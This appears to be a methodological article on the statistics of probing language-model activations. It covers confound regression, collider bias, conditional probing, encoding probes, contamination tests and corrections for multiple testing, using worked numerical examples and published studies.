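A simple check is to predict the confound from the residuals with the same kind of probe. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (Rane, de Man and colleagues, 2022) did this after regressing out sex and recruitment site, and found that nonlinear classifiers could sometimes still detect them. *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2020) proposes adjusting the model's predictions for the confound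 instead of its inputs.

A score that rises after regression is also a warning sign of leakage, though it may rise because the confound was masking the concept. Hamdan and colleagues' shuffling test can help distinguish the two, but it misses some leaks. In one of their simulations, it detected no leak until they shuffled the feature separately within each value of the confound.

### Poorly measured confounds

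Regression can remove only the confound that the researcher has measured. In the earlier example of the network that stores only length, the measured length m would correlate with the true length s at 0.9 if the long-or-short labels were wrong for 5% of the sentences, independently of politeness. The regression would then subtract 0.9m·u and leave (s − 0.9m)·u, which still has 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance in length.

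The remainder correlates with politeness at 0.8 × √0.19 = 0.35. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 along u, the probe's accuracy on politeness falls from 88% to 58%, whereas with a perfect measurement it would have fallen to 50%. On 200 held-out sentences, 58% accuracy gives p = 0.014, so the researcher would probably report that the network encodes politeness beyond length. Collecting more sentences makes this false result more significant, because a larger sample doesn't correct the measurement error.

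The same problem arises when a researcher accurately measures the wrong quantity, for example by counting characters when the network represents the number of tokens or clauses. The researcher can regress out several measures together, but this removes more of the concept.

### Variables that come after the concept

Some correlated variables lie on the path from the concept to the activation. For example, a network may recognise politeness through words such as "please". If the number of these words is regressed out, the probe can show only whether the network represents politeness beyond them. Balancing the words has the same drawback.

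Regressing out a variable that comes after the activation can do more damage. The reasoning study did this with response length, using activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If representing a problem as deductive led the model to write a longer answer, response length would be an effect of the representation being tested, and regressing it out would remove evidence for that representation.

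It can also create evidence for a concept that the activations do not contain. Suppose a layer stores only whether a message asks a question, as a = ±1, and that this is unrelated to politeness. Other parts of the network detect politeness, and the length of the reply depends on both, as a + p. Regressing a on a + p gives a coefficient of ½, and the residual is

a − ½(a + p) = ½(a − p)

Politeness is now in the residual, with its sign reversed. For half the messages the residual is zero and the probe is at chance, but for the other half the residual determines politeness exactly. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, although the layer contains no information about politeness.

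Statisticians call this collider bias. Chyzhyk and colleagues illustrate it with a hospital that admits people who have either of two diseases. The diseases are negatively correlated among its patients, even if they are unrelated in the population, because a patient without one must have the other. In the politeness example, the researcher can detect the error from the order of events. A reply that the model writes after computing an activation cannot have influenced that activation, so its length is not a confound and does not belong in Z. Held-out data do not reveal the error, because the researcher subtracts reply length there too.

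## What do the activations add beyond the confound?

In confound regression, the researcher subtracts length from the activations and also hides it from the probe. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, leaves the activations unchanged and lets the probe see the length. It compares two probes. One sees only the baseline features B, such as length, and the other sees B and the activation h side by side. The difference between their scores is what the activations add. In bits of usable information, this is

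I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

where H_V is again the lowest average cost of predicting the label Y with a probe from the family V.

If the network in the politeness example stores only length, both probes are right 90% of the time and the activations add nothing. If it also stores politeness, with the same noise as before, the second probe reaches 98.8%. After confound regression, a probe on the same activations was only 69% accurate because it no longer had the length. The regression had not destroyed the information, since a linear probe given both the residual and the length can undo the subtraction.

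Conditional probing has some of the same weaknesses as regression. If length and politeness always go together, the first probe is always right, and the gain is zero whatever the network stores. If 5% of the length labels are wrong, a probe using them scores 86%, and adding activations that store only the true length raises this to 89%. Conditioning on a variable that comes after the activation can also produce a misleading gain. In the earlier example, a layer stores only whether a message asks a question, and reply length depends on both that and politeness. A probe given reply length predicts politeness 75% of the time. Adding the layer's activations raises this to 100%, although they contain nothing about politeness.

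### Part of speech in deeper layers

Hewitt and Liang suspected that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Conditional probing can test this by using the word vectors from the input layer as the baseline.

Researchers had usually trained one probe on the word vectors and another on a layer, then subtracted the first score from the second. This penalises a layer for dropping information that the word vectors contain. Hewitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical layer that stores part of speech only when the word doesn't determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so this layer would score below the word vectors, even though it holds the part-of-speech information they lack.

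The table compares the two methods' results for part of speech, in bits. RoBERTa is a language model with 12 layers above its word vectors. Its figures are differences between the reported values.

| Layer | Layer's score minus word vectors' score | Gain from adding the layer to the word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ELMo, second | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa, 4th | 0.219 | 0.226 |
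| RoBERTa, 12th | 0.175 | 0.219 |

By the older method, RoBERTa loses 0.044 bits between the 4th and 12th layers, but the conditional gain falls by only 0.007 bits. Most of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word vectors already supply. In ELMo, the first layer's lead over the second shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Hewitt and Liang were right that word identity exaggerated this lead, but the first layer is still ahead, whereas the second was ahead when they measured selectivity.

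The result holds only for part of speech. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, conditioning on the word vectors shrinks the loss between the same two RoBERTa layers only from 0.119 to 0.089 bits. For names and sentiment, it doesn't change the trend.

The gain is sometimes negative, even though the second probe could in theory avoid this by giving the activations zero weight. With thousands of extra weights and limited data, training may not find that solution.

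### A gain depends on its baseline

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much activations help predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. The baseline combined five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. One task was multiple choice. In the other, a recall task, the models had to produce catalogue identifiers for software weaknesses and hacking techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. These are the AUROCs.

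| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The activations predict errors best in the recall task, but they also add the least to the identifier's predictions there. For Qwen, the identifier alone gives an AUROC of 0.9826, which leaves little room for improvement.

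Activations can seem to add information that the baseline simply left out. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the baseline included only the text of the option it chose. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline's score rose to 0.7689 and the gain from activations fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. About a third of the apparent gain was therefore available from the full response.

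Question difficulty had a similar effect in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which studies a model that runs its layers four times for each token. On 599 logic questions, adding activations read just before the final-answer line to a baseline of text length and token probabilities improved the prediction of correctness by 0.095 AUROC. When the baseline also included the length of the required proof and of the prompt, the gain was 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.098. On an earlier set of 680 questions, the gain persisted after the same change, at 0.106. The evidence that activations add something beyond difficulty is therefore mixed here.

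Combining the two kinds of input also takes care. The activations in that study have 24,576 numbers and the baseline has only a few, so a probe that penalises large weights, or an early step that compresses all the inputs together, can easily lose the baseline information. The second probe then scores about the same as one trained only on activations. Li and colleagues avoided this by training a separate predictor for each kind of information, then a small model to combine the predictions. The small model has one more input column when activations are included.

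### How much was there to add?

A small gain may mean that the activations hold little, or that even the full input contains little beyond the baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes dividing the gain by the room available for it. For a numerical target, the gain is the increase in R², and the share of the available room is

share = (R² of baseline and activations − R² of baseline) / (R² of full input − R² of baseline)

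Garg tested what activations add beyond a confound in small models that estimate an effect from the results of several studies. The right weight for each study depends on its reported sampling variance and on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the model has to infer. The target was the logarithm of the total weight, and the baseline predicted it from the sampling variances alone. When Garg moved to data in which sampling noise hid most of the variation between studies, the activations' gain over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the activations still achieved a 0.95 share of it, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation got worse.

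The share does not measure how well the model uses this information. On the original data, the same model's squared error was 3% above that of an ideal estimator that knew the true variation, but on the new data it was about twice the ideal estimator's. Researchers must also estimate the score for the full input, and if they underestimate it, the share comes out too high.

Garg also applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier studies had found that probes can decode the board state from the model's activations. The baseline's input included which player had placed each disc but not which discs had since been flipped. For labels of black, white or empty, adding the activations changed a linear probe's accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767. For labels of "mine", "theirs" or empty, relative to the player whose turn it is, accuracy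 rose from 0.808 to 0.989.

The activations contain nearly the whole board, but converting "mine" into "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. The combination is similar to the product of two numbers in the earlier example of usable information. A nonlinear probe reached 0.89 on black and white. A gain of zero therefore applies only to the kind of probe and the form of the label the researcher chose.

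Some published probes score little higher than a text baseline. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's classifier, which used only short sequences of words and characters from the same conversations, reached 0.92 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written these conversations to reveal the attributes, so the probes' accuracy is poor evidence that Llama represents its user's attributes. It isn't evidence against this either, because a model could infer age from the same wording. For these probes, Garg compared the probe and classifier scores but did not measure how much the activations add to prediction from the text.

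### Predicting activations from features

Conditional probing measures what activations add to the prediction of one concept. Neither it nor ordinary probe scores show which of two concepts accounts for more of the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model. Linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) and the speech sound, or phone, with 70.3%.

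The speaker and phone tasks have different classes and chance levels, and each score comes from the best layer for its task, so the scores don't show that the model represents speakers more strongly than phones. Speaker accuracy peaked at layer 12, where phone accuracy was only 46.3%. At layer 9, where phone accuracy peaked, it was higher than speaker accuracy, which was 63.6%.

Even on equally difficult tasks, a probe's accuracy would not measure how much of the variance in activations a concept accounts for. Suppose each activation has 100 numbers with equal variance, and one of them is +1 for one speaker and −1 for the other. A probe can identify the speaker perfectly from this number, although the speaker accounts for only 1% of the total variance.

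Shen and colleagues measure that share by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe has three steps.

1. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the activations from all the features together, and measure the unexplained variance on held-out data: UV = 1 − R².
2. Remove one group of features, such as speaker identity, and fit the regression again.
3. Take the rise in UV as the contribution of that group beyond all the others.

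Shen and colleagues compared the original wav2vec2 with versions further trained to recognise speech or to identify speakers. The first experiment used speaker identity, the probabilities of each phone, and 25 acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness. All the contributions are shares of the same variance, so they are on a common scale.

In the original and speech-recognition models, removing the acoustic or phonetic features raised the unexplained variance (UV) more than removing speaker identity did. Speakers were easier to decode from the original model than phones were, comparing the best layer for each, but speaker identity accounted for less of the variance in its activations. It contributed even less after training for speech recognition. In the last four layers of the speaker-identification model, the features together explained most of the variance, but without speaker identity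 they explained almost none. A probe could still decode phones from these layers above baseline, although phones contributed almost nothing to the explained variance.

A feature that explains little of the variance can still matter to the model, because later layers can amplify a small signal. A feature's measured share also depends on how the researcher represents it. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues represented words by vectors of 100 numbers. When they compressed these vectors to 25 numbers, the size of the acoustic group, the words kept about 57% of their contribution. With 10 numbers, they kept about 29%. Shen and colleagues point out that comparing the same feature across models is more reliable than comparing different features.

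That second experiment tested whether syntax contributes anything beyond the words. In BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2, removing either the words or the syntactic features raised UV, though removing the words raised it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that these models encode syntactic information that the words cannot explain.

Two problems weaken the evidence for this. First, the syntactic group included word position and sentence length. BERT adds a position vector to every token at its input, so position alone could explain some of the group's contribution. Second, the word vectors describe the words incompletely, since a linear classifier predicted part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy. A part-of-speech label could therefore improve the prediction by supplying information about the word that its vector lacks. Testing position separately and replacing the word vectors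 with an indicator for each common word would address both problems.

### Variance that two features share

If two features are correlated, some of the variance could belong to either. The encoding probe assigns this part to neither when the researcher removes one feature at a time. Variance partitioning, a standard method in regression, makes the shared part visible by also removing both:

shared = rise in UV without both − rise without the first − rise without the second

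In the politeness example, politeness p and length s correlate at 0.8. One number from the activations could be p + s plus noise in one network, and depend only on s, plus noise, in another. In both networks, p and s together explain 90% of the number's variance.

| Share of the variance | Network stores both equally | Network stores only length |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness alone accounts for | 9% | 0% |
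| Length alone accounts for | 9% | 32.4% |
| Either could account for | 72% | 57.6% |
| Unexplained | 10% | 10% |

The method correctly gives politeness no share of its own in the second network. In the first, removing either feature alone raises UV by only 9 points, while removing both raises it by 90. A researcher who removed one at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters much. No regression can divide the shared 72% between politeness and length, and only data in which the two vary separately would help.

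The shared part can be negative. If the number is p − s, knowing one feature helps little until the other is known too, and the two unique contributions add up to more than the joint one. It is therefore safer to treat the shared part as the result of a subtraction than as an amount of stored information.

Predicting activations from features has one advantage over reading the weights of an ordinary probe, which can miss an effect or give it the wrong sign. *The right tool for the right question* (Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup, 2017) describes a made-up brain in which a stimulus affects a visual region, which passes the effect on to other regions. In one of these, the stimulus raises activity with a slope of 1, and a regression from stimulus to activity finds this slope. A linear decoder that uses all the regions gives the same region a weight of zero, because it adds no information about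 the stimulus beyond what the visual region provides. If the researcher leaves out the visual region, the weight becomes −1/7, as if the stimulus suppressed activity there.

The advantage disappears when the activity causes the variable of interest. In their second example, a region that improves performance on a motor task gets a negative coefficient in the encoding model, because a hidden variable also drives a region that harms performance. Speaker identity and phones are properties of the recording, so the activations cannot have caused them. But Shen and colleagues did not assign speaker identity and phones at random, and a feature missing from the regression could still account for part of the contributions attributed to them.

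### Testing a probe against many nuisance features

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tries to rule out many surface features at once when testing for benchmark contamination, in which test questions have leaked into a model's training data and inflated its score. A model's activations may differ between questions it has seen and new ones, so a probe could separate a suspect set of questions from a reference set that the model has never seen. But the probe could also use any difference in topic, wording or date between the two sets.

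Braun first requires the sets to be exchangeable, so that nobody could tell from the text alone which set an item came from. The surest way to achieve this is to split one pool of items at random and put only one half into the training data. Other options are to write a new benchmark that matches the old one or to use held-out text from the same collection as the training data. Sets from before and after a model's training cutoff don't qualify. On WikiMIA, a popular test that uses such a split, Braun's text-based classifier separated the two sets with about 86% balanced accuracy without using the model under test.

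The activations come from the end of the question, before the answer. Contamination makes correct answers more likely, so a probe trained on activations from the answer might detect the model's competence rather than its familiarity with the question.

Next, Braun lists the nuisance features that a probe has to beat: the average word vector, short sequences of characters, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and how predictable the text is to another model. A classifier trained on all of these has balanced accuracy BA_nuis. The excess separability of layer ℓ is

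Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_nuis

This resembles conditional probing but compares two separate probes. In simulations without contamination, Braun found that testing whether Δ_ℓ is unusually high can give a false positive almost every time. Three other plausible choices also raised the false-positive rate above the intended 0.05.

| Rejected design | False-positive rate | Replacement | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
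| Highest excess over 1,200 nuisance features | 0.988 | Contrast between layers | 0.025 |
| Contrast that assumes a flat profile | 0.717 | Contrast relative to a placebo | 0.050 |
| Placebo with half as many items | 0.217 | Placebo of equal size | 0.067 |
| Resampling items with the probe fixed | 0.030–0.087 | Shuffling labels and refitting | 0.020–0.025 |

The first design fails when it controls for many nuisance features, because a classifier with more features needs more data. As the number of nuisance features rose from 96 to 1,200, the accuracy of the classifier trained on them fell from 0.652 to 0.570. This made the activations' advantage look larger and raised the false-positive rate from 0.030 to 0.988.

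Braun's replacement is a depth contrast, which gives later layers positive weights and earlier layers negative ones, with the weights summing to zero. In a simple version, if early layers score 60% and late layers 63%, the contrast is 3 points. Subtracting the same BA_nuis from every layer does not change this difference, so the number of nuisance features no longer matters. However, the nuisance classifier is then not part of the test and serves only to check that the sets are comparable. The contrast would also largely cancel a trace of contamination that appeared in early layers and stayed equally strong in later ones.

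The contrast also assumes that surface differences are equally easy to decode at every depth. When Braun made them 50% easier to decode with depth, the test gave false positives 72% of the time. In a second simulator, where they became harder to decode, it could no longer detect real effects. Braun therefore estimates the profile from a placebo comparison, which splits the reference set into two groups. The model has seen neither group, so contamination cannot explain any difference between them. The split follows a surface feature such as length, and a search adjusts it until the groups are about as easy to separate at the input layer as the real sets are. The test statistic is then

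T = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_ℓ of the placebo)

where w_ℓ are the weights of the depth contrast. Probe accuracy depends on the number of items, so the reference set must be twice as large as the suspect set to give the placebo comparison the same size as the real one.

Finally, Braun shuffles the labels and refits the probe after each shuffle. This includes the variation from training, which resampling the items with a fixed probe would omit. Refitting is fast because the probe is a ridge regression, so its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. With 1,000 items per set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after a short set-up, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for training every probe from scratch.

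The simulations clearly rule out the first two designs, but most settings had only 40 to 60 simulated datasets. A rate of 0.067 is four false positives in 60, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%. The argument about training variation is a stronger reason to reject resampling with a fixed probe than its rate of 0.087. That argument also applies to the confidence intervals of Li and colleagues, who resampled answers without retraining the predictors. Those intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, which matters most for the gain of 0.0016.

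### When the correction varies more than the null

Braun then tested real models. Four comparisons used text from the Pile, on which the Pythia models were trained, and matching held-out text. The nuisance classifier was at chance, between 0.490 and 0.521. None of the four comparisons showed contamination, as expected, since Pythia saw most of this text about once. The placebo profiles varied across layers by 3 to 4 points on the Pile and by 13 to 29 points on WikiMIA, where Braun gave no verdict because the sets were not exchangeable.

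The best test used models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random subset of PIQA benchmark questions to the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, either 7 or 50 times. Braun compared the added questions with those left out, reading either the full record or only the question.

| Copies in training | Text read | p-value | Variation of the correction relative to the null | p-value including it |
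|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

One result looked significant (p = 0.0075). It was strange because 50 copies should leave a stronger trace than 7, and because the statistic had the opposite sign when the probe used only the question.

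The explanation is that the placebo profile was estimated from one random split of the reference set, but the permutation test treated it as a known quantity. Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds and found that the correction subtracted to remove bias had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used to judge the result.

The variances of independent sources add, so with a ratio of 1.31, the null distribution should be √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as wide. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the null mean. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.48 standard deviations, or p ≈ 0.07. Braun widened the null distribution by adding random noise of the measured size to each permuted score, and got p = 0.0745.

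The problem did not appear in the simulations because they split the reference set by a variable closely related to the one that made the items differ. In real text, a feature such as length is only a rough substitute for that variable, so the split is closer to arbitrary. When Braun used a poorer substitute in the simulations, the variation of the correction rose about twentyfold.

The corrected p-value is uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only eight values. Assuming a normal distribution, the ratio of 1.31 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.87 to 2.7, which would put the p-value between about 0.03 and 0.20. Braun's method also assumes that the correction and the permuted scores vary independently, although both use some of the same reference items. Averaging the placebo over many splits would reduce the noise from choosing a split, but only a larger reference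 set would reduce the noise from having few items.

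## How should a study correct for many tests?

Braun's p-value of 0.0075 was the smallest of four, but probing studies often run hundreds of tests. Probing for 20 concepts at each of 20 layers takes 400 tests. If the network encodes none of the concepts, each test has a 5% chance of giving p < 0.05, so the study will produce 20 false positives on average.

A correction replaces 0.05 with a stricter threshold. Some corrections limit the chance of any false positive (the family-wise error rate), and others limit the expected share of false positives among the findings (the false discovery rate, or FDR).

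### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose a study runs m tests and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Write p₁ for the smallest and p_m for the largest.

- Bonferroni's method keeps every result with p ≤ 0.05/m.
- Holm's method compares p₁ with 0.05/m, p₂ with 0.05/(m − 1), p₃ with 0.05/(m − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and keeps the results before it.
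- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest rank i for which pᵢ ≤ 0.05·i/m, and keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values.

The first two control the family-wise error rate at 5%, and the third controls the FDR at 5%. These are their thresholds for ten made-up p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
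| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Results kept | 7 without correction | 2 | 2 | 6 |

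Bonferroni's method works because the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most m × 0.05/m = 0.05. Holm's method uses the fact that only true null hypotheses can produce false positives. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, all m₀ are still among the tests not yet kept when the first false positive occurs, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. Holm's method never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni's and needs no further assumptions, so simplicity is almost the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

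The third method limits the estimated share of false positives among the results kept. If the researcher keeps everything up to p = 0.028, the ten tests should produce at most 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 false positives on average. Six results are kept, so the estimated share of false ones is 0.28/6 = 4.7%. Keeping the seventh would raise it to 0.41/7 = 5.9%, which is over the limit. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, showed that their method keeps as many results as possible while this estimate stays within the limit. A result can therefore survive even if it misses its own threshold. If the fifth p-value had been 0.026 instead of 0.021, it would have survived because the sixth is below 0.030.

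The choice of correction method can change a study's main finding. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial that compared two treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes, nine of which had p-values below 0.05. After Bonferroni correction, only three differences remain significant, all in allergic reactions and bleeding. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's own method, the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095) is also significant.

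### What does a 5% false discovery rate mean?

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average proportion of a study's findings that are false, taken over many repetitions of the study, with the proportion counted as zero when a repetition has no findings. Controlling the FDR at 5% therefore doesn't mean that 5% of the findings in a particular study are false. For example, if the network encodes none of the concepts, every finding is false, so the method can only keep the average at 5% by finding nothing in 95% of repetitions. In this case, the FDR equals the family-wise error rate.

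The 5% also applies to the findings as a group. In the example above, the result with p = 0.028 is more likely to be false than the one with p = 0.001. Researchers screening thousands of features use the local false discovery rate to estimate the probability that an individual finding is false.

Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when one mistake would invalidate the conclusion, such as when a single treatment is picked from several that seem better than the standard one. Choosing one probe to monitor a deployed model is similar, because a false positive could mean deploying a monitor that detects nothing. They recommend controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) for screening, where a follow-up experiment will catch the false positives and the main concern is how many need checking.

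### Tests on neighbouring layers

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a false positive at one layer will probably come with one at the next. The expected number of false positives is still 20 out of 400, but the actual number varies more between studies. With independent tests, most studies would have between 12 and 28. If all 20 layers always gave the same result, 36% of studies would have none, and the others would have them in blocks of 20. These false positives would look unusually convincing because the concept would be significant at every layer.

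Bonferroni's and Holm's methods are valid even when the tests are related, but they can be much stricter than necessary. With 20 tests at each of 20 layers, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/400, or 0.000125. If the layers always agreed, there would effectively be only 20 tests, and a threshold of 0.0025 would be enough.

*Beyond IID* (2026) used a Holm-type correction for this reason when it compared 27 prediction methods on the same 142 datasets. After correction, 260 of the 351 pairs of methods differed significantly. However, the paper names the Holm–Šidák variant, which, unlike Holm's original method, assumes independence or a suitable kind of positive dependence. The difference hardly matters here, because the strictest threshold is 0.000146 for the variant and 0.000142 for the original.

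The original proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg method assumed independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high score on a test with no real effect must not make high scores on the other tests less likely. For one-sided tests with normally distributed scores, this holds if each test with no real effect has a zero or positive correlation with every other test. Probe accuracies at neighbouring layers probably come close to meeting this condition. The proof also covers discrete p-values, such as those from permutation tests.

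But a researcher can easily create negative dependence. Suppose a study tests whether layer 10 is better than layer 9 and whether layer 11 is better than layer 10. A lucky score at layer 10 makes the first difference larger and the second smaller, so the condition does not hold.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg method works under any dependence between tests if the researcher divides the 5% limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. With ten tests the sum is 2.93, which lowers the limit to 1.7%, and only the result with p = 0.001 survives. Holm's method keeps two results from the same list, also works under any dependence, and gives a stronger guarantee. With 400 tests the sum is 6.57, which lowers the limit to about 0.76%. Such a strict limit is worth accepting mainly when researchers expect many real effects.

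The ordinary version is probably adequate for most probing studies. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the worst case for a closely related test as bizarre and rare in practice, and report that negatively correlated normal scores raise its error rate only slightly with two tests.

### Too few shuffles

Corrections require very small p-values, which permutation tests can produce only with many shuffles. With B = 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 = 0.0099. For 400 tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at rank i is 0.000125·i, which does not reach 0.0099 until rank 80. The method will therefore find nothing unless at least 80 tests reach the minimum p-value or a larger number come close to it, such as 159 tests with p-values of 2/101 or less. If a network perfectly encoded 50 of the 400 combinations of concept and layer, the study would probably still report no findings.

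For any result to be significant under Bonferroni's method, 1/(B + 1) must be at most 0.000125, so B must be at least 7,999. Refitting 400 probes 7,999 times takes about 3.2 million fits. This is practical for ridge regression, which Braun used, but much less practical for probes that need step-by-step training.

He and colleagues' study of 35 word categories used 20 draws per null, so no p-value could be lower than 0.048. For any category to be significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, at least 34 would have to reach this minimum. By step 512, 33 categories had passed both controls, so none would have been significant after correction even if all 33 had beaten every draw. One more category at the minimum would have made all 34 significant. With so few draws, the result of the correction depends more on the resolution of the p-values than on the categories.

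More shuffles don't help if the data allow few distinct arrangements of the labels. If eight documents supply all the sentences and four are polite, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels to whole documents, so no valid test that shuffles whole documents can give a p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014.

*GOTabPFN* (2026) ran into a limit of this kind when it compared a model for tabular data with several others on eight datasets. The model beat every competitor on all eight, but the smallest p-value the test could give with eight datasets was 0.0078. Holm's correction raised this to 0.0703 for every comparison. With 16 datasets, every comparison was significant after correction, with p-values below 0.001.

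### Shuffling once for all the layers

A maximum-statistic test avoids the need for so many shuffles and adapts to the dependence between layers. For 400 probes, it has four steps.

1. Shuffle the labels among the sentences, using the same shuffle for every layer. If the concepts share the same sentences, keep each sentence's labels for all 20 concepts together.
2. Refit all 400 probes and record only the highest score.
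3. Repeat this B times.
4. For each real probe, count how many of the recorded maxima are at least as high as its score, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

The resulting p-values already account for all 400 tests. With B = 100, a probe that beats every recorded maximum has a corrected p-value of 0.0099. The test takes about 40,000 fits, compared with 3.2 million for Bonferroni's method.

Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the correlation between the layers' scores. Suppose that, without a real effect, each layer's score follows the same normal distribution. The 95th percentile of the maximum over 20 layers is then 1.64 standard deviations above the mean if the scores are perfectly correlated and 2.80 if they are independent. Real layers fall somewhere in between, and the shuffles provide an estimate of the threshold for them.

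However, the scores have to be comparable. With no real effect, accuracy has a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points on 40 held-out sentences and 1.6 points on 1,000. If one concept has only 40 sentences, its probes will produce most of the maxima and make the test far too strict for the other concepts. To prevent this, the researcher can standardize each score by subtracting the mean of its null distribution and dividing by that distribution's standard deviation. The shuffles also have to preserve any strata or groups in the data, as in a single permutation test.

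*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applied this idea to studies that compare the activations of two networks. These studies often score the similarity of every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks can have a higher maximum score even if their activations are unrelated. Some similarity scores also rise by chance when the activations are high-dimensional.

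Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which inputs in one network corresponded to which in the other, and recalculated the maximum each time. Earlier studies had reported that networks become more similar as they grow. After this calibration, the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity but remained for measures of whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

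*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that interpretation but uses the same calibration. The study compared 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each of the 204 model pairs, it used 500 shuffles to get one p-value for the highest score over all pairs of layers. It then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to these p-values. All 204 were significant for the nearest-neighbour measure.

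This combination also suits the 400 probing tests. The researcher can take the maximum over the 20 layers to get one p-value for each concept, then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the 20 concepts. A single concept can now be significant with 399 shuffles. A significant result shows only that the concept is decodable at some layer, so the researcher needs another step to identify the layer.

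### The score of the best layer

When a researcher picks the best-scoring layer, its measured accuracy is too high on average, even if the p-value is corrected for the number of layers tested. Suppose the true accuracy is 70% at all 20 layers, and the researcher measures it on 200 held-out sentences. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 20 measured accuracies would average 76%. The actual excess is smaller because the layers are tested on the same sentences.

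Selecting the candidate with the highest measurement harms confidence intervals most when the evidence is weak. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated many candidates, picked the one with the highest measurement, and calculated an ordinary 90% interval for its true value. When the candidates did not really differ, the interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of simulations. It did so in 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong signal, because the candidate with the highest true value then nearly always had the highest measurement too.

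Researchers can avoid correcting for every layer by choosing the layer and testing it on different data. They train probes at every layer, choose one layer using a validation set, and measure its accuracy on a separate test set. That accuracy is unbiased, and an ordinary p-value is valid for that layer. With 20 concepts and 20 layers, they need to correct for 20 tests instead of 400. Splitting the data leaves fewer sentences for each step. If the claim is about new documents or sources, the test set has to come from them. If the researchers choose another layer after seeing the test result, the accuracy is no longer unbiased and the p-value is no longer valid.

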